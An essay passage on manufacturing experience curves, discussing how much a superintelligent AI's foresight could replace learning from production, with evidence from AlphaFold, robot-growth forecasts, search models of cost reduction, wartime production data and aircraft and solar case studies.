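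The results are weaker for unusual proteins, such as those that can switch between two quite different shapes. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026), a review, describes a test on 92 of these proteins whose alternative shapes were in AlphaFold's training data. AlphaFold's success rate was 35%, even after about 300,000 attempts. It succeeded with one of seven proteins outside the training data. The review attributes the successes largely to memory of known structures. Seven is a small sample, and a version that other researchers retrained without the alternative shapes still predicted 57% of them in a broader set of proteins. Even so, a designer of new machines would be working mostly on unfamiliar cases.

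AlphaFold therefore counts against both extremes. Its makers needed a huge number of measurements, so it doesn't show that thought can replace experiments. But biologists made those measurements in laboratories, one structure at a time, not by manufacturing proteins for sale and working down an experience curve. Their results turned out to apply to hundreds of millions of proteins that nobody had measured.

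A new technology may have no such archive. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that even learning vastly more from each example doesn't help an AI where the relevant examples don't exist. Reed is writing about how AI systems become good at jobs, and thinks that for most jobs the available text is like chess commentary without the games. Manufacturing has a similar gap between textbooks, which anyone can read, and records of what went wrong on a particular line, which companies keep to themselves. But Reed's strongest cases involve markets, where the data don't exist until customers choose, whereas an engineer can measure a mould as soon as it exists.

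### Which facts have to come from production

The part of Ruthenis's argument that survives is that production is one source of information among several, and not a special one. Designers can get many facts more easily elsewhere, and it is often well known which ones. A commenter on the nanobot essay quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that nobody calculates the strength of a particular grade of steel from the laws of physics. Engineers look it up in a table, or clamp a sample in a machine and pull until it breaks. They then use the figure to design any number of bridges and cars.

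The lid factory needs several kinds of facts. Tables list how much the plastic shrinks as it cools, but not how unevenly a particular mould cools. A heat-sensitive camera could reveal that before the first lid is made. A simulation that included the corrected cooling might then predict the hairline crack that the warp would have hidden. Cheap AI would make this kind of measurement and simulation more attractive, because it lowers the cost of analysing a measurement but not the cost of making a lid.

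Other facts are harder to get early. Suppose the mould wears, and after 100,000 lids the rims no longer seal. A designer could heat and cool a spare mould 100,000 times without making any lids, but only if they thought to test for wear. If wear mattered only when a batch of plastic was slightly damp, the designer would have to think of that too. The factory would run into the problem even if nobody had thought of it, but would make a great many bad lids in the process.

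## The view that intelligence means more learning per unit made

Two teams can learn different amounts from inspecting the same 400 warped lids. One might only count the rejects, while the other might measure every rim, compare the warp with the mould's temperature, and find both the uneven cooling and the beginnings of the hairline crack in one afternoon. People who take the middle position between practice and foresight expect a superintelligence to learn like the second team, and so to need fewer units.

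Effective experience is cumulative production weighted by how much the producer learns from each unit. If a factory run by AI learns ten times as much from each lid as an ordinary factory, its first 1,000 lids give it as much experience as 10,000 would give the ordinary factory. If the advantage stays tenfold, AI lowers the experience curve by a fixed proportion. If the advantage grows with production, the curve gets steeper, and the gap between AI and human costs keeps widening.

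### Robots that build robots

The disagreement came up in a debate about how fast robots could multiply. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is a self-described "rough research note" from the research organisation Forethought about what would happen if robots directed by AI could build more robots, and the factories to make them, without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with today's physical technology the stock of robots and other machinery could double about once a year. American manufacturers add value each year worth about half of their physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, and they expect AI to shorten this by running the factories better than people do.

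The doubling time would then shrink as robots became cheaper to make. If a robot takes half as much effort to build, the same factories can make twice as many a year. How soon that happens depends on the experience curve for robots. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data on this, so they collected figures from other industries on how many times production must double before cost halves. The third column below converts their figures into learning rates.

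| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | Equivalent learning rate | What is being doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% | Output |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% | Output |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% | Output |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% | Output |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% | Research spending |
| Moore's law (computer chips) | 0.2 | 97% | Research spending |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% | Research spending |
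| Robots | 1 | 50% | Output (no raw data) |

The rows based on research spending measure something different from the others. The chip figure is a 97% fall in cost for each doubling of cumulative research spending. Henderson's figure is a fall of about 25% for each doubling of the number of chips made, so halving the price would take 2.4 doublings. Davidson and Hadshar defend mixing the two measures by assuming that research on robots will double whenever the number of robots does, since more robots supply more data and more chances to experiment. That assumption may be reasonable for their forecast, but the difference between the measures matters more for the question of foresight, because a cost that falls with research spending might fall just as far if the researchers did their work before the factory opened.

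Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, which corresponds to a learning rate of about 20%. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. If this pattern continued without limit, there would be infinitely many robots after six years, so something must stop the acceleration before then.

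They assume that energy would eventually limit the number of robots. By their estimate, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 10¹⁴ humanoid robots, a billion times the number built by early 2025. If production has to grow 100,000-fold to make the doubling time ten times shorter, robots would be doubling every few days by the time they reached that limit. If it has to grow 1,000-fold, they would be doubling every few hours, and if it has to grow only tenfold, in less than a second. The last figure is not believable, but the range shows how much a long forecast depends on the slope of the curve. All the slopes in the table come from industries run by humans.

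### One jump or a steeper curve

A reader of the online version objected that a superintelligence would need fewer experiments and less hands-on practice than people, so it should need fewer doublings to halve the cost of anything.

One of the two authors replied that the learning rate might not change. The author guessed that a superintelligence would learn ten times more from each unit and experiment than people do. Costs would drop once, when AI took over from people, and then follow the human curve again. If people needed 100 billion robots to cut the doubling time to a month, a superintelligence would need 10 billion.

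The reader tested this view by applying it to makers less intelligent than Tesla's engineers. Suppose some ten-year-olds with wealthy parents ran a robot factory. If lower intelligence only reduced learning per unit by a fixed proportion, the children could match Tesla by making, say, ten times as many robots. The author agreed that this was unlikely. The children might never build a working robot, or might stop improving while their robots were still hugely expensive. Human engineers might likewise get stuck at a higher cost than a superintelligence could reach.

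The author still objected to a permanently steeper curve. A superintelligence that began by learning ten times as much from each unit would eventually learn more than 1,000 times as much, and the author saw no obvious reason for the ratio to grow. The reader answered that very large ratios occur whenever engineers get right on the first attempt something that others reached by trial and error. Modern engineers could build a rope bridge strong enough for 100 people on the first try, whereas an ancient culture might have needed a thousand failures. Food scientists can detect a toxin and add a cooking step to remove it, which traditional cooks might have taken thousands of years to discover by chance.

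These examples are good evidence for foresight but weaker evidence for a steeper experience curve. The bridge engineers succeed because they know the physics and have measured the rope, so they did most of their learning before they built anything. The example doesn't imply that the cost of their second and third bridges would fall faster. The example of the ten-year-olds is a better argument against a fixed ratio of learning to units made, although it may only show that a maker needs some minimum ability before practice helps.

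By the end, the author had come closer to the reader's view. People needed a lot of trial and error to arrive at the scientific method, which then let them learn far more from each trial. A superintelligence might find a comparable improvement, perhaps worth a ratio of 10,000 to one. A sudden improvement would lower the curve, while a gradual one would make it look steeper. Neither the author nor the reader had data, but the reader was willing to bet that carmakers' curves have different slopes, while the author expected any such differences to be temporary.

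### What a tenfold advantage is worth

At a learning rate of 20%, the exponent b in Wright's formula is about 0.32. A maker with ten times the effective experience therefore has costs of:

10^(−0.32) ≈ 0.48

or 48% of the human level at the same output. Learning ten times as much from every unit thus cuts costs by about half, which is useful but much less than the number ten might suggest. The figure of ten is itself a guess, and only measurements of how many trials AI systems need can replace it.

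How soon the saving arrives depends on whether the AI can learn more from the old production records. The author estimated that once production had doubled under a superintelligence, effective production would be 20 times the original figure. Suppose people make 1,000 robots, and AI then takes over and makes 1,000 more. The AI learns as much from its 1,000 as people would from making 10,000. Adding the original 1,000 gives 11,000, or 11 times the starting figure. To reach 20 times, the AI would also have to learn ten times as much from the first 1,000 robots as people did, by studying the records of how they were made.

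An AI could sometimes learn more from existing records, because it could read all of them and engineers rarely have time to. But if the lid factory's staff had only counted the rejects, no later analysis could recover the mould temperature. The Samsung engineer's complaint that sensors often miss the relevant signal applies at least as much to old data as to new.

If the records are good enough, cost falls by 52% when AI takes over, before it has made anything, and then by 20% with each doubling. If the records are useless, the first doubling under AI cuts cost by 54%, the second by 28%, the third by 23%, and later ones by close to 20%. A single jump can therefore look like a steeper curve for several doublings, and anyone comparing two carmakers over a short period could easily confuse the two patterns. Settling the reader's bet would therefore take a long run of data.

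An entirely new product has no old records to learn from, so without foresight the AI's first unit costs as much as anyone's. Its second unit costs 46% as much as its first, compared with 80% for an ordinary producer, and its 101st costs about as much as an ordinary producer's 1,000th. Foresight would make the first unit cheaper too.

### How large the ratio would have to become

Suppose instead that AI starts at the same cost as people but has a learning rate of 30%. The table compares this case with human production and with an AI that has a tenfold advantage from the start. The last column shows how many units people would have to make for each unit the AI makes to match its costs on the steeper curve.

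| Cumulative output, relative to the start | Human cost (20% rate) | AI cost, ten times the learning | AI cost, 30% rate | Human units needed per AI unit to match the 30% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 48% | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 23% | 31% | 4 |
| 100 | 23% | 11% | 9% | 16 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 5% | 3% | 62 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.08% | about 3,900 |

The author was right to worry about the ratio. A change from 20% to 30% implies that the AI gets about 60 times as much out of each unit once output has grown 1,000-fold, and about 4,000 times as much once it has grown a millionfold.

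The AI with the fixed tenfold advantage has lower costs than the one with the steeper curve until output has grown about 47-fold. The early doublings of the robot population also take the most time, so a fixed advantage could save more time overall than a steeper curve. In the example where the doublings took six years in total, starting with ten times the effective experience would shorten that to about 2.8 years, while a learning rate of 30% would shorten it only to about four. Over the whole billionfold increase, however, the tenfold advantage only cuts the final doubling time by about half, while a steeper curve can cut it from hours to minutes.

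### Why trial and error produces a power law

Whether the ratio could grow depends on why costs follow this kind of curve. Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, proposed that makers try changes at random and keep the ones that reduce cost. The cost at any time is then the lowest found in the trials so far.

In the simplest case, each trial produces a cost anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the current cost is 0.5, half of all new ideas beat it. When the cost is down to 0.01, only one idea in 100 does. An idea that succeeds halves the cost on average, but each halving makes the next success half as likely. After t trials the expected cost is:

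c(t) = 1/(1 + t)

so cost halves roughly every time the number of trials doubles. That is a learning rate of 50%, which is too fast for most products. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, use a more general version in which the chance of beating a low cost c is proportional to c^γ. A higher γ (gamma) means that good ideas become rare more quickly. If γ is 3, halving the cost makes the next success an eighth as likely, and the learning rate is about 21%, close to Wright's figure for aircraft labour.

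Muth's theory of random search is also consistent with the slow early progress, irregular gains and eventual end to cost reduction seen in real curves. The people in the model never get better at searching, so the curve comes entirely from improvements becoming rarer.

The model's horizontal axis shows the number of trials, not units produced. McNerney and colleagues note that researchers use cumulative production as a stand-in for effort, which is hard to measure, and that investment, research spending or time might serve as well. If a factory tries something new with every thousandth lid, trials and lids rise together, but the model would work equally well if all the trials took place in a laboratory. It therefore can't show whether production itself lowers costs, and answering that question requires factory data.

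### What better judgement does to the curve

Few engineers try things at random. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that an intelligent designer should do better than random search by drawing on science, engineering and earlier designs. The simplest way to add such a designer to Muth's model is to have the designer screen ideas mentally before anyone tries them on a machine.

If the designer's judgement were perfect, every physical trial would be an improvement. In the simplest version of the model, each trial would halve the cost, so ten trials would reduce it to about a thousandth of its starting level. Random search needs about 1,000 trials to do the same, because it halves the cost only with each doubling of trials. With perfect judgement, cost would therefore no longer follow a power law. This is the purest form of the foresight view, though the designer would still have to come up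 with good ideas before recognising them.

Suppose the designer recognises every good idea but also lets through one bad idea in 100. This hardly matters while good ideas are common, because almost everything that passes the test works. When only one idea in 10,000 is good, about 100 bad ideas pass for every good one, so the factory needs about 100 trials for each success, compared with 10,000 for random search. When only one idea in a million is good, the factory needs about 10,000 trials and random search needs a million. The designer's advantage over random search rises to about a hundredfold and then stays there.

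Screening with a fixed error rate therefore makes the curve steeper for a while and then leaves it lower by a fixed proportion, roughly as the author predicted. At a learning rate of 20%, a hundredfold advantage reduces cost to about 23% of the human level. The size of the advantage depends on how accurately the AI judges ideas, not on how fast it thinks. An AI that considers a billion ideas a second still has to test the bad ones that look good, so once it can generate ideas faster than the factory can try them, more speed adds little.

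The advantage can keep growing only if the error rate keeps falling. It might, because a failed trial also reveals where the designer's simulation was wrong. To maintain a learning rate of 30% while people stayed at 20%, the AI would have to make its judgement about 60 times more accurate as output grew from 1,000 times to a million times the initial level. That is conceivable for a product whose physics the AI can model better and better, but much harder to imagine when the errors come from something nobody can measure, such as tiny differences between two machines.

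A designer who understands plastics may think of better ideas as well as reject bad ones more quickly. McNerney and colleagues write that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are at generating improvements, although they admit that it is hard to measure separately. If AI could lower γ from 3 to 2, the learning rate would rise from 21% to 29%. Random-search models thus allow intelligence to change the slope, but they don't explain how. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises this family of models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology, where much of a superintelligence's advantage might lie.

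### When the search runs out

Muth assumed a fixed population of technological possibilities, so his curve eventually flattens. If there are only 1,000 ways to mould a lid, a factory that has tried them all can't improve further, however many lids it makes. An AI that learned ten times as much per trial would reach the same lowest cost after about a tenth as many trials, and would then stop improving too.

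Some limits are the same for everybody. Perfect yield would cut the cost of a working lid from ten cents to six, the cost of moulding it. To go lower, the factory would need a different plastic, a thinner lid or a faster machine. The reader's example of a plateau was firewood. Its price probably stayed about the same for hundreds of thousands of years, until mechanised logging, even though people gathered more and more of it.

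*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976) distinguishes applied research, which searches among random possibilities, from basic research, which improves the average possibility or opens up a new set to search. At one plant-breeding station, an older programme produced about one new variety for every 13,000 candidates, while a newer programme running during the same period produced nine, each requiring about 2,700 candidates. This roughly fivefold improvement came from changing the set of candidates the breeders searched, and planting more of the old candidates would not have produced it.

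In this theory, the ten-year-olds run out of possibilities early because they can't think of or carry out most of the designs that an engineer would consider. Human engineers would be in the same position if a superintelligence could use designs that the engineers could not. Beyond the human plateau, the ratio of the AI's learning per unit to that of humans would have no upper limit, because no number of extra units would let people catch up. But the AI's advantage would then come from having found a better technology, so calling it "more learning per unit" would be misleading.

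### How interdependent parts set the slope

McNerney and colleagues found another influence on the slope, which is how many parts of a design each change affects. They treat a product or process as a set of components, each with its own cost. The search goes like this:

1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find all the components that a change to it would affect, including itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for each of them.
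4. Keep the changes if the total cost of that group falls, and otherwise discard them.

One component might be moving a box across a room. A forklift does it at first, and a conveyor belt might do it more cheaply, but the belt could get in the way of other steps and make them more expensive.

The more components a change affects, the more things have to go right at once. If each change affects d components, the chance that their new total comes out below a low cost C is proportional to C^d. When d is 2, halving the cost makes the next success a quarter as likely, and when d is 3, an eighth as likely. In the long run, cost falls with the number of trials t as:

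c ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

The table gives the result for γ = 1, where the individual components are as easy to improve as in Muth's simplest case.

| Components affected by each change | Increase in trials needed to halve the cost | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 2 | 4 times | 29% |
| 3 | 8 times | 21% |
| 5 | 32 times | 13% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 7% |

The number of components doesn't affect the long-run slope, although a product with more of them takes longer to start improving. A complicated machine whose parts don't interfere with each other can improve as fast as a simple one.

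Most real designs are uneven, and a bottleneck limits how fast their cost falls. A component can get cheaper when engineers change it directly or when they change another component that affects it. For each component, McNerney and colleagues take the route that affects the fewest other components. The component whose best route affects the most others improves most slowly, comes to dominate the total cost, and determines the slope. In one of their simulations, a single bottleneck among seven components caused long periods without progress, followed by sudden large drops in cost.

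The ratio could grow even if AI does not become ever more perceptive. Suppose human engineers keep a design in which each change affects three components, while an AI finds one in which each change affects two. The learning rate rises from 21% to 29%, almost the same increase as in the earlier comparison. As costs fall, improvements become rarer for both, but much faster for the humans, so each AI trial is worth a growing number of human trials. The AI would not have to redesign everything, because freeing the worst bottleneck could be enough. But the advantage would come from the design, so human engineers who copied it would get the steeper curve too.

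### Evidence from patents, and the limits of simpler designs

In *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, Basnet and Magee (2017) tested the prediction on 27 technologies, whose performance had improved by 3% to 65% a year. They could not find enough engineering diagrams of which parts affect which, so they used patents. Two researchers read 60 patents on batteries, capacitors, wind power, solar cells and medical scanners, looking for words that tend to appear when one part causes problems for another, such as "prevent" and "undesirable". They tried 30 candidate words on 430 more patents, kept six, and counted them in the patents for all 27 technologies.

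Technologies whose patents contained fewer of these words improved faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation between technologies. The p-value was 0.002, so the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. The word count is a crude measure, since a patent can mention a problem that has nothing to do with interacting parts. Basnet and Magee also measured improvement per year, not per unit or per trial. The result supports the idea that interdependence slows progress, but it does not confirm the formula for the slope.

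It also leaves open how far a designer can choose the amount of interdependence. Basnet and Magee describe an argument by the engineering researcher Whitney that physics often determines this. Computer chips process information at very low power, so their designers can make one part of a circuit have almost no effect on the next. Designers can't do this with machines that handle a lot of power, such as jet engines, because the parts have to be matched to each other to transfer power efficiently. These machines also produce side effects, such as heat, on a scale similar to the power they handle. Limits on weight and size also push engineers to give each part several jobs.

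The parts of a chip's circuit are well separated, but the process of making it is highly interdependent. The Samsung engineer described a change at step 50 causing defects at step 350. An AI trying to speed up learning in chip factories might do better to look for a process with fewer interacting steps than to analyse each wafer more cleverly. Robots resemble jet engines more than circuits, because a heavier motor in the wrist needs a stronger arm, which needs a stronger shoulder and a bigger battery. A more intelligent designer would still have to deal with the motor's weight.

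## Does accumulated production itself lower costs?

All three positions assume that making more units lowers costs, and they disagree only about whether a better designer could get the same result from fewer. An experience curve shows only that cost fell while cumulative production rose, which could happen for other reasons. If most of the fall comes from new machinery, research or progress in other industries, people learn less from production than it appears from the curve, and there is less of that learning for foresight to replace.

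Suppose a lid factory's staff learn nothing from making lids, and its costs fall by 20% every three years only because its suppliers develop better machines and plastics. If cumulative production also happens to double every three years, costs will fall by 20% with each doubling, and a graph of costs against cumulative production will look like a perfect experience curve.

### Steady growth makes time and volume look alike

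Sahal showed in 1979 that this happens whenever cost falls, and cumulative production grows, at a steady percentage rate. Let cost C fall at a rate m and cumulative production X grow at a rate g, so that after t years:

C = C₀ · e^(−mt)

X = X₀ · e^(gt)

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives:

C = C₀ · (X/X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's formula with b equal to m/g. In the example, m is about 0.074 a year and g is about 0.23, so b is 0.32, which corresponds to a 20% learning rate. If sales doubled every 18 months instead, and the suppliers' machines improved no faster, the same factory would appear to have a learning rate of about 11%.

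Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared the rival explanations by testing how well each one forecasts costs. They used data on 62 technologies, from beer and aluminium to transistors, covering 10 to 39 years each. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date, then measured how far its forecasts missed the costs that followed. Wright's law forecasts from cumulative production. Their version of Moore's law, generalized from computer chips, uses only the date and assumes that cost falls by the same percentage every year. Goddard's formula uses only annual output, on the theory that large-scale production lowers costs.

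Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well. Accuracy depended far more on the technology than on the formula. Goddard's formula, which uses only current output, did worse over short periods, which suggests that past output carries some additional information. Nagy and colleagues also tried combining cumulative production with a time trend, which might have separated their effects, but the formula forecast so badly that they dropped it, even though it fitted past costs well.

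The two laws nearly tied because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. When Nagy and colleagues calculated m/g for each technology, it closely matched the b they had measured directly, as expected from Sahal's argument. Their database didn't contain enough technologies with unsteady production growth to tell the two laws apart.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how irregular production would have to be, using data on 51 products and technologies. Suppose someone estimates a time trend from m yearly changes in cost (m now being a number of years) and uses it to forecast τ years ahead. If σ is the typical size of the random part of each year's change, the expected squared error is:

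σ² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future surprises, and the second from having estimated the trend on so few years. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, Wright's law has exactly the same expected error. If its growth rate has varied in the past, Wright's law does better, because the second term is multiplied by:

r²/(r² + s²)

where r is the average growth rate and s is how much it typically varied. (This assumes that the average stays the same in future.) With average growth of 20% a year and a typical variation of two percentage points, the multiplier is 0.99. Even if Wright's law were entirely true, it would have almost no chance to show it.

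Cumulative production is usually that smooth, because one bad year hardly changes the total of all past output. In a later study of war production, Lafond and colleagues give the example of purchases for the US Army Air Forces in 1942 and 1943. The monthly growth rate of output varied by about 4.7 percentage points, but that of cumulative output varied by only about 0.6.

A close fit to the curve is therefore weak evidence about causes. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) compares the cost of launching a kilogram into space with the cumulative payload capacity launched. Each 1% increase in cumulative capacity went with a 0.34% fall in cost, a learning rate of about 21%. Since the turn of the century, the curve has accounted for 95% of the variation in cost. But the measure deliberately includes the effects of new generations of rockets and changes in the market as well as learning, and cheaper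 launches also attract more payloads.

### Cheaper goods sell more

A separate problem is that lower costs can themselves raise cumulative production, because customers buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model of how much this can distort the curve, which Lafond and colleagues set out. Let a be the yearly fall in cost that would happen without any production, and b the true effect of experience. Let d be the yearly growth in demand that would happen at a constant price, and ε the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If production grows steadily, anyone who plots cost against cumulative production will measure:

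apparent b = (a + b·d)/(a·ε + d)

Suppose that outside progress cuts costs by 5% a year, demand would grow by 10% a year anyway, and each 1% price cut raises sales by 1%. If there is no learning from production, the true b is zero, but the apparent b is 5/15, or 0.33, so an analyst would report a learning rate of about 21%. If the true learning rate were 7%, the analyst would report about 24%.

Researchers can add a time trend to the analysis to see how much cumulative production still explains, but this can't reliably separate the two effects when time and production have moved together. In a study of renewable energy, adding a time trend greatly reduced the apparent effect of experience. Levitt and colleagues had detailed records from a car plant, but they still got opposite signs for time and experience when they used weekly data. They needed the much larger set of daily data to get a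 consistent answer.

### War production as a natural experiment

To separate the causes, researchers need products whose output rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost. American military production in the Second World War included hundreds of such products. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and orders kept changing with events on the battlefield. The government also reduced its criteria for placing contracts from twelve in 1940 to three by March 1942, dropping price and ranking speed of delivery first.

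Ford began making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September, and had cut output sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling more or less throughout. This counts against economies of scale as the explanation, because the hours per car should then have risen when output dropped. It is still consistent with a time trend, in which labour falls as time passes regardless of how many cars are made. Mishina, by contrast, found that productivity at Boeing's Seattle plant, which built the B-17 bomber, stopped improving when the company cut production, and rejected cumulative output as the cause of the earlier gains.

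Data on a single product can't show whether production itself lowers costs, so Lafond and colleagues assembled three large datasets, including data from Ford's archives and a formerly classified handbook of munitions costs. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the monthly fall in cost was associated with a product's own cumulative output and how much was a trend shared by all products. The table gives their estimates of the effect of experience as learning rates.

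| Data | Measure of cost | Average monthly fall | Learning rate once the time trend is removed | Share of the fall due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours per unit | 6.6% | 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Total cost per unit | 0.8% | 4% | 60% |
| Seven branches of the War Department | Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 54% |

In the version published in 2022, Lafond and colleagues conclude that experience and outside progress contributed "in roughly similar proportions". Once they allowed for both, the current rate of output made almost no difference.

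The evidence is firmest for labour hours, where the effect of experience remained when Lafond and colleagues let each product have its own time trend. For contract prices, the same change made the effect disappear, although the uncertainty was large enough that the original estimate could still be right. They also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. They estimated that American firms had made about 60,000 aircraft before the war and 300,000 during it, so they credited every aircraft model with prior experience equal to a fifth of its wartime output. Other plausible guesses raised the share of the cost decline attributed to the time trend, but not above about 70%.

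The half of the cost decline that Lafond and colleagues attribute to experience includes the effects of anything that grew along with a product's own output, such as machinery or research. They don't try to separate these effects from learning, so their figure is an upper estimate of how much costs fell because staff learned from making the product.

The time trend also combines different causes. For labour hours, it amounts to a fall of 2.2% a month, or about 23% a year. That is far faster than ordinary progress in the rest of an economy, so it probably doesn't come only from better methods and materials arriving from outside. Some of it may come from engineers and managers at the factories solving problems because they had another month to work on them, however many units they had made. If so, faster thinking would speed up part of what is classed as outside progress.

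### Machinery that looks like learning

If the lid factory buys a faster machine after its first million lids, labour per lid will fall from then on, and a graph of labour per lid against cumulative production will make the fall look like a result of having made the first million. Economists made this mistake with Liberty ships, one of their favourite examples. American yards built these cargo ships to a standard design during the Second World War, and the labour needed for each one fell dramatically. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the fall to learning by workers and yards.

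Thompson reexamined the case in 2001 using better records of the yards' investment. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning and that most of the gain in labour productivity came from additional equipment. Lower quality explained part of the rest, since less careful welding reduces the hours needed per ship without any learning.

Other studies of American factories support this. Bahk and Gort followed individual plants and found that the improvement that had seemed to come with the passage of time vanished or reversed once they accounted for how modern each plant's equipment was. This suggests that what looks like learning by a whole industry often comes from new machines.

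Jovanovic (1995) adds that firms spend heavily at the start of production on training, extra engineers and getting new equipment to run properly. This spending raises productivity for years afterwards, and the gains are easy to mistake for a free by-product of output. Jovanovic still thinks learning by doing probably matters a great deal, because there are so many examples.

A planner can often buy machinery before production starts. The Liberty yards could have installed much of their later equipment at the beginning if they had known what to install and had been able to get it in wartime. They may have learned some of what to install by building the first ships. Thompson's finding therefore means that practice wasn't the only possible source of a large part of the gain, but it doesn't prove that the yards could have chosen the right equipment on the first day.

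### Aircraft that became harder to build

The best evidence that people learn from production comes from a case where the learning was later lost. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records of the labour that went into almost every one of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. For the first 112 planes, the records look like a textbook experience curve with a learning rate of 30%. Plane 112 took 226,000 hours of labour, about a sixth as many as the first.

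The hours per plane then rose to a peak at plane 181, in March 1980, even though Lockheed had by then made far more planes than it had at the low point. Airlines' orders had been erratic, and annual output had ranged from 4 planes to 42. Neither cumulative production nor steady outside progress can explain this rise. When Benkard added a time trend to Wright's formula, the result implied that technology was getting worse.

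Benkard's explanation is that experience decays. Let E be Lockheed's stock of experience at the start of a month, and q the number of planes it finished in the month before. Then:

E(this month) = δ · E(last month) + q

If δ (delta) is 1, nothing is lost and E equals cumulative production. Benkard estimated δ at 0.96, so 4% of the stock disappeared every month and only 61% survived a year. Allowing for this loss removed more than three-quarters of the model's error and reproduced both the fall in hours and the later rise. Benkard also tested a 1977 strike, the cost of speeding up or slowing down the line, and the prices of oil and aluminium, but none explained the hours nearly as well. To deal with reverse causation, Benkard relied on changes in output that could be traced to factors such as world income and oil prices, which affected airlines' orders but not the skill of Lockheed's workers.

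Decay on this scale undermines the idea that costs depend on cumulative production. At a steady rate of output, the stock of experience stops growing once monthly losses equal monthly gains. With δ at 0.96, that happens when the stock equals 25 months of output. A factory making 20 planes a year would level off at about 42 planes' worth of experience, however many it had built, and could exceed that only by building faster. Benkard calculated that making a single model at 40 a year instead of 20 would have reduced the average labour per plane by 13%. Under Wright's formula, the rate would have made no difference for the same number of planes.

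The same thing may have happened unnoticed in many older studies. Military contractors usually built at a steady pace, which makes a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting look much the same as a higher rate with some forgetting.

Lockheed's experience was also partly specific to the version of the plane it was building. In 1978 the company began using the same line and plants to build a version with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors. Only about 70% of what workers had learned on the earlier versions carried over, and the first of the new planes needed about 25% more labour than another of the old ones would have.

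Most of this knowledge was skill that workers gained by repeating a task. Lockheed rarely changed its methods once production had begun, and a worker might spend four weeks on one assembly before starting the next. People who left took their skill with them. The union contract also let senior workers move into vacant jobs, so filling one vacancy sometimes meant moving and retraining people in as many as ten positions. AI would help here mainly by preserving skill, since software-controlled robots aren't subject to staff turnover, and their owners can store what the software has learned until a slump in orders ends.

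At the car plant, by contrast, new workers on a second shift matched the first shift's defect rate almost at once. Levitt and colleagues found that workers had been important in discovering problems, but that most of the resulting knowledge was held in the plant's systems for measuring and improving its work. Such knowledge stays when a worker leaves, and it is also the kind that a planner could most easily have supplied in advance. Manual skill is much harder to write down than an instruction such as "use this plastic" or "have a second person check that bolt", which anyone can follow on the first car, provided that someone has thought of it.

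### Research that follows volume

The statistical studies infer causes from how costs moved. A more direct method is to examine what people did to lower them. Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, did this at a large American chemicals company. They drew ordinary experience curves for 221 specialty chemicals, then used interviews and the company's detailed records on costs and research to find out why some curves were much steeper than others.

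Costs had fallen most closely in step with production for the chemicals that the company had singled out for special efforts, especially research on how to make them. Sinclair and colleagues found that production experience had generally neither prompted nor guided this research. If the chemists had learned from production what to fix, the results would still fit the usual explanation, that companies learn to cut costs by producing more.

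Research and volume went together because a company gains more from improving a process it expects to use a lot, and a product that has sold well is likely to keep selling well. Suppose a research project costs $50,000 and would save half a cent on every lid. It pays for itself only if the factory makes at least ten million more lids. Managers will approve it for their bestselling lid and turn it down for one that sells a few thousand a year. The bestseller's cost then falls as its cumulative production rises, even though nobody has learned anything from making the earlier ones.

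This is one company in one industry, and chemistry may be unusually favourable to research because a small laboratory reactor can reproduce much of what happens in a large one. But solar modules, which have one of the steepest experience curves of any energy technology, have a similar history. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the Causes of Cost Reduction in Photovoltaic Modules*, used a formula for the cost of making a module to calculate how much changes in each variable had contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. They then attributed those changes to research, economies of scale or learning by doing. Better efficiency in turning light into electricity made the largest single contribution, almost a quarter of the total. Public and private research was the most important underlying cause. After 2001 economies of scale became almost as important, while learning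 by doing played a smaller part throughout.

The method requires judgement, since a factory engineer's improvement might count as either research or learning by doing. Even so, it explains how subsidies for buying solar panels could have lowered costs without companies learning much from production. The subsidies created a large market, and companies paid for research and bigger factories because they expected to sell to it.

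Funk and Magee, cited by Lafond and colleagues, found substantial progress in technologies that nobody was yet selling, when there was hardly any production to learn from. This is hard to reconcile with the view that production must come first, though the researchers developing these technologies were still making and testing prototypes. Research can also raise measured costs. In India, unit costs in research-intensive industries tended to rise with experience, perhaps because the research had gone into making better products.

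### How much of the curve thought could replace

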